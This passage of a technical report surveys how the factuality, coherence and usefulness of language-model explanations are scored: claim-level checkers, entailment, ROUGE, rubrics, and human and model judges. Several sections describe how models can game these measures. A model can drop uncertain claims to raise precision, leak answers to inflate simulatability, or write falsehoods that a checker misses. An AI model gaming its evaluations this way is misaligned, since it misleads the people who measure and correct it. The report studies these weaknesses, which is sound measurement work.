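FActScore reports only this figure. Recall, in the ordinary sense, would be the share of all the relevant facts that the text includes, but nobody has a complete list of the facts an answer should contain. SAFE and VeriScore use a target number of supported claims, $K$, in its place:

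$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

They then combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The score is 0 if the evidence supports no claims. Three invented explanations show how much depends on the target:

| Supported claims | Precision | Recall, K = 16 | Mean, K = 16 | Mean, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
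| 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 16 of 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Ranking by precision alone puts the six-claim explanation first. A model can therefore raise its precision without learning anything if it leaves out every claim it is not sure of. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding precision in training shortens answers. Because of this problem, Min and colleagues recommended reporting the number of facts per response and the share of refusals alongside the precision score.

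The harmonic mean corrects this, but when K is 16 it ranks the last explanation, with 24 unsupported claims, above the one with six claims, all supported. When K is 4, the six-claim explanation ranks first, so the choice of K can change which model looks more factual.

Song and colleagues set K for each kind of question at the median number of claims that the tested models produced, so a model's score depends partly on how many claims the other models make. Their values ran from 11 for ordinary chatbot requests to 32 for prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is a lower target. In Song and colleagues' tests, one version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per response and averaged 43.5, while an earlier version wrote about 16 and averaged 56.0. They attributed the gap to recall. *HalluLens* (2025) reports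 that under SAFE, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8 per cent, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64.

A good explanation is often short. The sound version of the crisps explanation makes about five claims and needs no more, but it would score as badly incomplete against a target taken from encyclopaedic answers. The separate counts of supported and unsupported claims are more informative than either summary score for comparing two ways of training a model to explain.

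### Why reasons are harder to check than facts

Biographies consist largely of names, dates and events. Explanations also contain words like "because" and "therefore", which cause problems at two stages of the procedure.

The first step, splitting an explanation into claims, can lose the links between them. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one solidified the other. If the splitter drops the link, an explanation with a bad inference can get a perfect score. For example, "Airliners pressurise their cabins, so the bag swells" consists of two true statements, but the reasoning is backwards, because the bag would swell more in an unpressurised cabin.

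If the splitter keeps the link, evidence for the claim can be harder to find. Claims from GPT-4's answers to questions on the forum Explain Like I'm Five averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biographical claims, and often no single page states the whole of a long claim. VeriScore rejected the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era because no search result mentioned the two together. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55 per cent of the claims, contradicted 3 per cent and left the rest undecided. VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported", so an unsupported claim is usually one that the search neither confirmed nor contradicted, and it may well be true.

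A model that states its reasoning could therefore score worse than one that lists facts and leaves the reader to connect them. None of these experiments measured the size of that penalty, but it would bias any comparison between training methods whose models differ in how much reasoning they state.

Explanations also contain claims about the input. "The video cuts off the speaker's correction" may be the most important sentence in a fact-check, but a web search can confirm it only if somebody has already written about that video. The checker needs the video, or at least a description of it. Quotation is also a problem, because an explanation of why a story is false usually has to repeat the story. *Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that rejects a story about four children dying right after a coronavirus vaccination. If a splitter extracts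 only the claim that the children died, the correct rebuttal is counted as a factual error.

Finally, a claim can be true without supporting the answer. The passage about oxygen at 30,000 feet would have a precision of 1.00 as an explanation of the swollen crisp bag. In early experiments by Chen and colleagues, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney, said that it had few details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. That answer would have scored well on both precision and recall. Min and colleagues' annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, which lowered the score, but the automatic version checks only whether the source supports each fact. SAFE does check relevance, though Song and colleagues found that this step also discarded claims worth checking.

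### Comparing an explanation with a supplied source

When an explanation is supposed to be based on a particular document, the checker can compare its claims with that document directly instead of searching for evidence. A common tool for this is a textual entailment model, which takes a passage and a statement and predicts whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither.

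If the passage is The Conversation's account of cabin pressure, "the cabin air is thinner than at sea level" follows from it, "the cabin air drops to the same pressure as the air outside" contradicts it, and "manufacturers fill crisp bags with nitrogen" does neither. Checking entailment therefore separates intrinsic hallucinations, like the second claim, from extrinsic ones, like the third, whereas FActScore and VeriScore label both unsupported.

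*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compares this approach with two others. Question-answering checks generate questions from the text, answer them from the source and see whether the answers match, which takes several models and a lot of computation. Similarity checks measure the overlap in words or meaning. The two crisps explanations show the weakness of similarity checks, since the false version shares most of its words with the sound one.

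Early entailment models processed the whole document at once and often performed poorly, so later ones divide the source into segments and combine the results. Ye and colleagues note that even the best automatic measures miss subtle errors and sometimes penalise accurate text. They therefore score each pair of summaries with one similarity measure and one entailment measure, and discard the pair if the two measures rank the summaries differently. This should remove many wrong labels, but it can't remove errors that both measures make.

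Their summaries are one sentence long and restate the source. An explanation also draws conclusions from its source, so more of its sentences are likely to be labelled "neither", a category that doesn't distinguish reasonable inferences from inventions. Zarharan and colleagues had human raters score how consistent an explanation was with its source text, from 0 to 4. The raters also answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether the explanation added information found in neither the source nor the claim under review.

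### Repeated sampling as a sign of uncertainty

Some methods use no external evidence. They ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree, on the theory that fabricated claims vary more between answers than facts the model learned in training.

*From Fragments to Facts* (Bansal, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to models that explain whether Hindi news stories are true. For each story, the model writes five explanations with high randomness. The researchers average the model's next-token probabilities over each whole explanation. They then compute how much each token's average varies across the five explanations, and take the mean over the vocabulary. They call the result Finesse and treat a high value as a sign of hallucination.

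This is a rough proxy. Five accurate explanations in different words will vary more than five copies of the same mistake. Averaging over positions also discards word order, so "the gas pushes harder than the cabin air" and "the cabin air pushes harder than the gas" look nearly alike. Finesse is computed per story, not per explanation, so it can't show which of two explanations contains the error. Methods that compare the content of the samples avoid some of these problems, but no sampling method can catch an error that the model makes consistently.

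### How often checkers err

A checker whose average score is accurate can still be unreliable on individual claims. Min and colleagues compared several automatic checkers with human labels on biographies written by three systems, and found that retrieval made a large difference. Human labels put the share of supported claims in InstructGPT's biographies at 42.5 per cent. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1 per cent when it judged from memory and 47.6 per cent when it was given passages from Wikipedia.

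A checker built on a small Llama model came within 1.4 points of the human score for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but was 9.9 points off for the third system, PerplexityAI. ChatGPT, when used as a checker, was more accurate on individual facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which raised the total score. The Llama checker made mistakes in both directions, and they largely cancelled out. This cancellation is fine for ranking models over thousands of claims, but it helps much less when the score decides which of two explanations, with perhaps ten claims each, becomes the chosen text in a preference pair.

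People don't agree perfectly either. Song and colleagues' three annotators agreed unanimously on 82 per cent of the 50 claims they all checked.

The validation closest to this report's subject comes from Bansal and colleagues, who tested their factuality score, Actuality, on explanations. Actuality runs the whole claim-level procedure in one prompt. GPT-4o-mini, with a web search tool, picks up to 15 important sentences, labels each 1 or 0 and returns only the average, so a reader can't see which sentences failed. For the test, the researchers took two sentences from each of 200 explanations, half about true news and half about fake news. Three students checked every sentence.

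| | GPT-4o-mini: accurate | GPT-4o-mini: inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: accurate | 205 | 25 | 230 |
| Students: inaccurate | 55 | 115 | 170 |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the students on 320 of the 400 claims, or 80 per cent, which Bansal and colleagues call strong alignment. However, it accepted 32 per cent of the claims that the students judged false (55 of 170), while it rejected only 11 per cent of those they judged true.

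Errors of this size shrink the differences between texts. If the same rates held everywhere, an explanation in which a share $p$ of the claims was true would receive an average score of about

$$0.32 + 0.57\,p$$

An explanation with no true claims would score 0.32 and a perfect one 0.89, so a real improvement of 10 points in accuracy would appear as a gain of less than 6. The checker's error rates may also change during training if the model learns to write falsehoods that the checker misses. The students could consult ChatGPT with web browsing as well as Google, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o-mini.

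Scores from different checkers are not interchangeable. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored the same answers with FActScore and with ANAH-v2, a checker that judges whole sentences. Answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model got 49.2 per cent from ANAH-v2 and 19.4 per cent from FActScore. The evidence available to each checker is a more likely cause of the gap than FActScore's finer splitting, which usually raises scores. A sentence with one error and three correct facts fails outright under ANAH-v2 but earns partial credit under FActScore. The ranking of the models also changed, with the Llama model second of nine open models under ANAH-v2 and fourth under FActScore.

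### Tests with short questions

The hallucination rates that companies and newspapers quote often come from a different kind of test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built one such test, *AA-Omniscience*, for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Models answered 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer such as a name, date or number. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if they were confident. Another model graded each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

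The hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or skips. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and skips 1, while another gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and skips 60. The first has a hallucination rate of 90 per cent and the second 25 per cent, although the second gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

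Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions. Its predecessor was at 92 per cent, so rates can change quickly between versions.

These figures are good evidence of whether a model admits ignorance, but they do not score explanations. Each test question covers one specified fact. In an explanation, the model chooses and connects several claims, may have a source to follow, and can support a correct answer with a false claim. Errors also become more common as a text goes on. Min and colleagues found that every system they tested was markedly less accurate in the later parts of its biographies, and warned that short answers could not reveal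 this.

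## Scoring coherence, relevance and usefulness

Claim-level checkers miss faults in an explanation's order and relevance. To catch these, researchers use rubrics, which are lists of questions that a rater answers about each explanation, or automatic measures of structure and relevance. The choice matters because two measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### Four rubrics

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) studied explanations for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Raters saw the explanation first on its own and then with the question and the correct answer.

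| Shown to the rater | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | Is it factual? | Generally false; partly true; generally true; need more information |
| Explanation only | Is it grammatical? | Yes; no |
| Question and answer too | Does it add anything new? | Yes; no |
| Question and answer too | If so, is the new information relevant to the answer? | Yes; no |
| Question and answer too | If so, how much is there? | Not enough; enough; too much |
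| Question and answer too | Is the explanation acceptable? | Yes; no |

The third question is there because some explanations in early trials merely restated the question with the answer filled in, which can be true and grammatical without explaining anything.

Hiding the question at first should stop raters from approving a statement just because it suits the answer. But some statements make little sense alone. A rater who reads "the factory sealed the bag near sea level" can't know which bag. Only 2,958 of the 3,750 ratings included a verdict on factuality, and only 1,761 included one on amount. A model that seldom adds anything relevant could therefore still get a good average for amount from the few explanations rated on it.

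In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) asked eight questions about each of 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions. They asked which answer the explanation supports and how many stars it deserves overall. They also asked whether it is well written, related to the question, factual and free of unnecessary information, how much new information it gives, and whether it shows why one answer is better than the others. Well-written explanations usually score well on everything else too, so good prose could have served as a shortcut to a good rating. To prevent this, the researchers added versions that a language model had rewritten for fluency alone.

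If a model's explanation supports a different answer from the one the model gave, ACORN treats this as a sign that the explanation is not faithful to the model. Such a mismatch is informative, but agreement between the two answers is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model can easily write a fitting justification for an answer it reached some other way.

Many fact-checking rubrics descend from *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), in which raters ranked competing explanations on three criteria. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) reproduces their wording. Coverage means that the explanation includes the important points. Non-redundancy means that nothing in it is repeated or irrelevant, so a poor rank could reflect either fault. Non-contradiction means that nothing in it contradicts "the claim and the fact check", which is an awkward test when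 the claim is false, because a good explanation then has to contradict it. The version in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021) mentions only the fact check. Ranking is also limited because the better of two explanations may still be bad.

*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) presents a system that predicts the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts and explains its predictions. Three practising advocates used written descriptions of each score to rate the explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity, linking (how well the facts and legal reasoning connect to the outcome) and usefulness to a legal practitioner. For usefulness, 1 means no practical help, 3 means that the explanation may miss key points or feel generic, and 5 means that it mirrors real legal reasoning. No criterion covers accuracy. The advocates had the case documents and may have marked errors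 down under another criterion, but the scores alone don't show whether they did.

### The crisps explanations under one rubric

A careful rater might score the five crisps explanations as follows on six of ACORN's questions. All five would fail the question about contrasting the answers, because none mentions another option.

| Version | Answer supported | Well written | Related | Factual | New information | Unnecessary information |
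|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Lower pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sufficient | No |
| One false claim | Lower pressure | Yes | Yes | No | Sufficient | No |
| True but disordered | Lower pressure | No | Yes | Yes | Sufficient | No |
| True but beside the point | None | Yes | No | Yes | None | Yes |
| Not what drove the answer | Lower pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sufficient | No |

The false version differs from the sound one in only one column, and a lenient rater might miss that difference. ACORN's criterion is whether the stated facts are *generally* true, and about four of the five claims are. The "partly true" option in the staged rubric fits this case better.

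The disordered version also fails in one column. ACORN's question about writing covers grammar and fluency as well as coherence, so the score alone would not show which was at fault. In the staged rubric, the disordered version would pass every question before the last, because each sentence is grammatical and the information is new, relevant and sufficient. The advocates' criteria of clarity and linking are better suited to identifying this fault.

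The oxygen passage fails in four columns, although a rater who interpreted "related" loosely might count it as related because it mentions pressurised cabins. The last version necessarily gets the same scores as the first.

### Overlap with a reference explanation

The automatic measures that need the least computation compare a generated explanation with one written by a person. ROUGE counts shared words (ROUGE-1), shared pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) or the words in the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed (ROUGE-L). Each version is usually reported as the harmonic mean of the fraction of the generated text that matches and the fraction of the reference that matches.

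Suppose the reference is "The bag swells because the cabin air presses on it less than it did at sea level." Changing "less" to "more" makes the sentence false. An accurate paraphrase would be "Thinner air in the cabin pushes more weakly against the packet, so it expands."

| Compared with the reference | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence with one changed word | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
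| Accurate paraphrase | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

METEOR, a related measure, also counts words with the same stem and listed synonyms as matches, and it lowers the score when the matching words are scattered. BERTScore represents each word in its context as a vector (a list of numbers) and matches it with the most similar word in the other text. Both measures will probably treat the paraphrase more fairly but still penalise the false sentence only slightly, because 16 of its 17 words are identical to the reference and "more" and "less" occur in similar contexts.

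ROUGE-1 also ignores order entirely. The disordered crisps explanation would score a perfect 1.00 against the sound one.

These faults affect real comparisons. Atanasova and colleagues trained two systems to select four sentences from a long fact-checking article as an explanation, and trained one of them to predict the verdict as well. The system trained only to select sentences had the higher ROUGE-L score, 31.6 against 30.9 out of 100, but raters preferred the other for coverage and overall quality. Even sentences chosen to match the journalist's own summary scored only 39.3, so a low score partly reflects differences in wording.

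Nair and Anish's work shows a sharper contrast between automatic scores and advocates' ratings. On the larger of their two datasets, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B beat GPT-4o mini on METEOR, 23.8 to 21.9, and matched it on ROUGE-1. But on a five-point scale for linking, the advocates gave Qwen's explanations 3.29 and GPT-4o mini's 4.96. They read only 25 explanations per model, though sampling is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.67 points. BERTScore agreed better with the advocates, ranking their two favourite models above the other two on both datasets. However, all four models' BERTScores were within 1.4 points of one another, and with so few models the agreement could be chance.

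### Entailment between sentences

Entailment models can test coherence without a reference explanation. In 2020, Kotonya and Toni proposed three such tests for explanations in fact-checking. Strong global coherence requires every sentence of the explanation to entail the claim under review. Weak global coherence requires only that no sentence contradict the claim. Local coherence requires that no two sentences of the explanation contradict each other.

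Zarharan and colleagues applied all three checks to explanations of public health claims. They tested seven models with and without worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned two of them, which made 16 set-ups. In one task the model explained a verdict the researchers supplied, and in the other it chose the verdict as well. Each check therefore produced 32 scores to compare with the score for journalists' explanations.

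| Check | Journalists' explanations that pass (%) | Model scores above that, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global coherence | 22.0 | 6 |
| Weak global coherence | 93.0 | 4 |
| Local coherence | 75.2 | 17 |

The models outscored the journalists slightly more often than not on local coherence, but seldom on the other two checks. Their advantage was much clearer with human raters, who judged ten of the set-ups on seven criteria, including repetition, consistency and missing information. Of the journalists' explanations, 19 per cent met all seven, compared with 23 to 48 per cent for the models.

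Both the coherence checks and the references have faults, so we cannot conclude that the models explain health claims better than journalists do.

The global checks work badly for false claims. An explanation of why a claim is false contradicts the claim, so Zarharan and colleagues, following Kotonya and Toni, relabelled such contradictions as neutral. As a result, any explanation of a false claim passes the weak check, and false claims make up 31 per cent of the test set. The strong check requires every sentence to entail the claim, so a good explanation of a false claim fails it.

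Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, had the highest strong-coherence score of the 32 models. When asked to explain why it was false that the Obama administration had shut down the Amber Alert programme for missing children, it just repeated the claim. That reply is factually wrong and explains nothing, yet it passes all three checks because it entails the claim and has no second sentence to contradict.

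Very short explanations benefit in the same way. Llama-70B with examples in its prompt answered the Amber Alert question in one sentence that said only that the programme had not been shut down. This set-up had the highest weak-coherence score of all, but the raters judged that it left out more important information than any other set-up they examined.

Local coherence is closer to the ordinary meaning of "coherence", but the entailment model seems to find many contradictions that aren't there. It found one in about a quarter of the journalists' explanations. Human raters, who scored 52 of these explanations for internal consistency from 0 to 4, deducted four points in total, all from explanations of three claims labelled "unproven". Across the models' explanations, the correlation between local coherence and the raters' consistency scores was almost zero in both tasks. This is partly because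 nearly every explanation was consistent, which leaves little variation to correlate with. But the other automatic scores, including ROUGE, did hardly better on any criterion, and no correlation with the human ratings was stronger than 0.24.

The journalists' explanations were also a poor reference standard. The models worked from a summary of each article, written by GPT-3.5, and explanations lost marks for anything not in the claim or the summary. The journalists had written from other sources and their own knowledge, so half of their explanations failed this criterion, though an explanation that failed could still be accurate and helpful. The explanations had also been collected automatically, and nearly 100 verdict labels had been merged into four.

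Supervised fine-tuning on the journalists' explanations raised Vicuna-13B's ROUGE-L overlap score from 17 to 27 on the task of choosing and explaining a verdict, but the share of its explanations with information from outside the claim and summary rose from 0 to 37 per cent. By the wider definition of hallucination, which counts statements the source does not support, the fine-tuned model hallucinated more despite its higher score. The raters checked the added information only against the claim and summary, so some of it may have been true.

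### Entailment between explanation and answer

An entailment model can also check whether an explanation agrees with the answer it accompanies. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) turned each verdict into a sentence, such as "The claim is refuted by the evidence", and measured how often the explanation entailed it. This should catch the oxygen passage, which implies nothing about the bag. It would not catch the false crisps explanation, which leads to the right answer, or an explanation that merely states the verdict.

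Sun and colleagues also measured relevance more directly. Before the model wrote an explanation, they gave it three pairs of agreeing or conflicting phrases from the claim and the evidence that seemed to influence its verdict. They then counted how many of these pairs the explanation mentioned and how many others it added. The best model mentioned 44 per cent of the listed pairs, and 20 per cent of the pairs it mentioned were not on the list. An explanation could score well on these measures and still describe the conflict wrongly.

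### Step-by-step measures

Other measures treat an explanation as a chain of steps. ROSCOE, which Golovneva and colleagues published in 2022, is a set of scores that compare the steps with one another and with the source text. One score uses an entailment model to find the two steps most likely to contradict each other, then subtracts the probability of that contradiction from one. A single pair of steps can therefore give a long explanation a low score, which is too harsh if the model is wrong about that pair.

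ReCEval, published by Prasad and colleagues in 2023, divides each step into premises and a conclusion. It checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether it contradicts anything earlier, and whether the step makes the final answer easier to predict. The last check addresses relevance, so true statements that don't help predict the answer should score poorly.

Step measures suit the disordered crisps explanation better than sentence-pair checks do. "So the bag swells" contradicts no other sentence, wherever it appears, but at the start of the text it has no premises to follow from. The false version is harder because its argument is valid and only its premise is wrong. The bag would swell if the cabin air dropped to outside pressure. The explanation should therefore pass a measure of reasoning alone, and detecting the error requires a source or some knowledge of aircraft.

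Later work has mostly trained models to label individual steps as right or wrong, especially in mathematics. ProcessBench, a test from 2024, measures whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in a solution. A reader can often confirm that a mathematical step is wrong from the written solution alone, which is less true of a step in an explanation of cabin pressure or a health claim.

### Predicting the answer from the explanation

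A usefulness rating is the rater's opinion of an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* instead uses the term "utility" for a direct test of whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. One such test is simulatability, which measures how much better a person or another model predicts an answer with the explanation than without it. The answer is usually the one the explaining model gave.

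The difficulty is leakage, which happens when an explanation gives away the answer. For example, "The answer is lower air pressure, because that is the correct option" lets any reader predict the answer perfectly but teaches them nothing.

Zarharan and colleagues used a simple version of this test, in which raters read an explanation and said which verdict it implied. GPT-4, given the correct verdict and no examples, did best, with an F1 score of 79 out of 100 (F1 combines precision and recall, and was averaged over the four verdicts). But 44 per cent of its explanations repeated the claim, and the researchers warn that a model can do well on this question without explaining much. When GPT-4 had to find the verdict itself, the score fell to 53. Some of that drop must come from wrong verdicts, so it is not a measure of leakage alone.

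In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed a correction called leakage-adjusted simulatability. They first test whether a reader model can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation counts as leaking. They then compute the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two gains with equal weight. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The raw gain is 31 points and the adjusted gain is 17.5.

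The correction reduces the reward for leaking but does not remove it. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the reader predicts the model's answer to an altered question. This test is harder to pass by leaking the original answer, which may no longer apply.

None of these versions measures factuality. The false crisps explanation points to "lower air pressure" at least as clearly as the correct one does, and a reader might find it more persuasive. A training method could improve simulatability while making explanations less accurate.

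### Adding the aspects together

Researchers often want a single score to rank models or to decide which of two explanations becomes the chosen text in a preference pair. The simplest way to get one is to add or average the scores for each aspect, but higher scores on other aspects can then offset a drop in factuality.

This happened in Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiment, although they did not add up the scores themselves. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question, one by taking the most probable word at each step and four by random sampling. The researchers trained a smaller model on people's yes-or-no judgements of whether explanations were acceptable, then used it to pick the best of the five. On 156 CommonsenseQA questions, it picked a randomly sampled explanation over the one made from the most probable words. Human raters then scored both on scales from −1 to 1.

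| Aspect | Default explanation | Explanation picked for acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Grammar | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| New information | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Support for the answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average of these four | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Acceptability, asked separately | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The average rises by 0.18 and acceptability doubles, but factuality falls by a small, statistically significant amount. It did not fall on SNLI, where the picked explanations were, if anything, slightly more factual. Explanations that add new information have more chances to be wrong, and judging them by overall acceptability does little to catch the errors. Across all the explanations rated for Wiegreffe and colleagues, acceptability correlated with factuality at only 0.17, compared with 0.31 for grammar. Preference pairs labelled by overall acceptability would be a similarly weak guide to factuality.

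An alternative is to count only the explanations that pass every criterion, so that good grammar can't compensate for a false claim. Zarharan and colleagues did this, but a pass rate can also hide how explanations fail. When GPT-4 explained verdicts supplied by the researchers, 37 per cent of its explanations met all seven criteria without examples in the prompt and 38 per cent with them. Without examples, its main fault was repeating the claim. Adding examples made this much less common, but the share of explanations containing information from outside the claim and summary rose from 4 to 38 per cent.

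## Human raters and language-model judges

Researchers apply these rubrics using people, a model judge (a language model prompted to rate other models' output), or a model judge whose ratings they have compared with people's on a small sample. People miss more factual errors when the wording is confident, and model judges accept more wrong answers when a plausible explanation comes with them. Preference training can change a model's style as well as its accuracy, so a careless rating study could make the training appear to have reduced hallucination when it had not.

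### Choices in a rating study

Lay raters can report whether they found an explanation clear or useful, but they are less reliable on whether it is true because they may not know the subject. Experts know the subject better, but they cost more, so studies that use them are often small. In Nair and Anish's study, for example, advocates read 25 explanations per model.

Raters can score each explanation on a fixed scale, choose the better of two, or rank several. Fixed scales can show that every explanation is bad, which a ranking can't, but one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Choosing between two explanations avoids that problem and produces preference pairs directly, but it doesn't show how much better the chosen one is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compromised by showing raters two responses side by side and having them score each one separately.

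Raters should not know which system wrote a text. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Even with the names removed, raters may recognise a model by its formatting, for example if only one model uses bold headings. Raters also need evidence to check claims against and enough time to use it.

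Sun and colleagues followed most of this advice in a study of fact-checking explanations. They recruited 12 native English speakers online to rank 120 explanations of 40 claims. Each participant saw 10 claims, each with two evidence documents, the model's verdict and three explanations. One explanation came from an ordinary prompt and the other two from versions of the researchers' method. The explanations had neutral labels and appeared in random order.

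Two of the three explanations that participants ranked came from Sun and colleagues' method, so random ranking would have put one of those two first about 67 per cent of the time. Participants did so 68 per cent of the time for overall quality, which is no better than chance, and 73 per cent of the time for helpfulness, which is only slightly better. Sun and colleagues take these results as a consistent preference for their method.

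Their design had three raters per claim. Extra raters average out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that all raters make. When comparing models, rating more explanations usually improves precision more than adding raters does. If quality varies as much between explanations as ratings of a single explanation vary between raters, rating 300 explanations once each gives an average with half the variance of rating 100 explanations three times each. Several raters per item are still necessary for measuring agreement and for labelling training pairs, where each label matters individually.

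### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Some of it is luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

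Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything. In this invented example, two raters check 100 explanations for factual errors and report the same number of errors.

| | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters report an error | 46 | 2 |
| Only one rater does | 8 | 8 |
| Neither does | 46 | 90 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | 0.29 |
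| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

When errors are rare, raters can agree often by chance. If each rater marks only 6 per cent of items as errors, two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 89 per cent of the time, so 92 per cent agreement is barely better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike kappa, it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of items labelled as errors. This estimate shrinks as errors become rarer, so AC1 stays high.

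The low kappa is informative for a study of hallucination, because the two raters agreed on only 2 of the 10 explanations that either of them thought contained an error. These counts are clearer than any of the coefficients. Some researchers prefer AC1 when nearly every item gets the same label, because the make-up of the sample then seems to lower kappa and alpha unfairly.

For scores on a scale, many studies report Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items. If one rater gives four explanations 1, 2, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although they never give the same explanation the same score. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that raters use the scale in the same way, which matters if the study counts explanations above a pass mark or if different raters score different models.

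Agreement on explanation quality is often low. Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, introduced HiSS, a method in which a model splits a news claim into parts and checks each part with questions and, where needed, a web search. Three raters scored explanations of 34 claims on a scale of 1 to 3. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.30 for readability, 0.36 for coverage, 0.38 for overall quality and 0.42 for non-redundancy. The raters therefore disagreed 58 to 70 per cent as much as they would have by chance.

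Averages can still be informative at this level of agreement. Explanations by journalists averaged 2.69 overall, those by HiSS 2.54 and those by an older system 1.74. The older system's score is probably too low to be explained by noise, but the gap between HiSS and the journalists could easily be noise. None of the criteria covered factuality.

Agreement was even lower in Sun and colleagues' ranking study. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was below 0.16 in 18 of 20 combinations of criterion and claim set. Some disagreement about helpfulness is legitimate because readers need different things, but this doesn't justify disagreement about factual errors.

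### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects people's ability to find factual errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable, and included a baseline without this instruction. Paid online raters, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each response contained a factual error. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. These figures exclude refusals.

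| Instruction to the model | Responses with a factual error, according to online raters (%) | According to the researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Write assertively | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The online raters reported about a third as many errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. By the raters' counts, a training method that made explanations more assertive and less accurate would have appeared to improve factuality.

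The researchers knew their own hypothesis, which could have influenced their checking. The cautious responses were also shorter and had fewer claims to get wrong, which may explain their lower true error rate. But length can't explain why the online raters missed so many of the errors in assertive text. Hosking and colleagues also tested complicated vocabulary, which made no significant difference to the number of errors the raters reported.

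Ratings of overall quality were no more reliable, since they correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. In a separate experiment, one group of raters scored overall quality while another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

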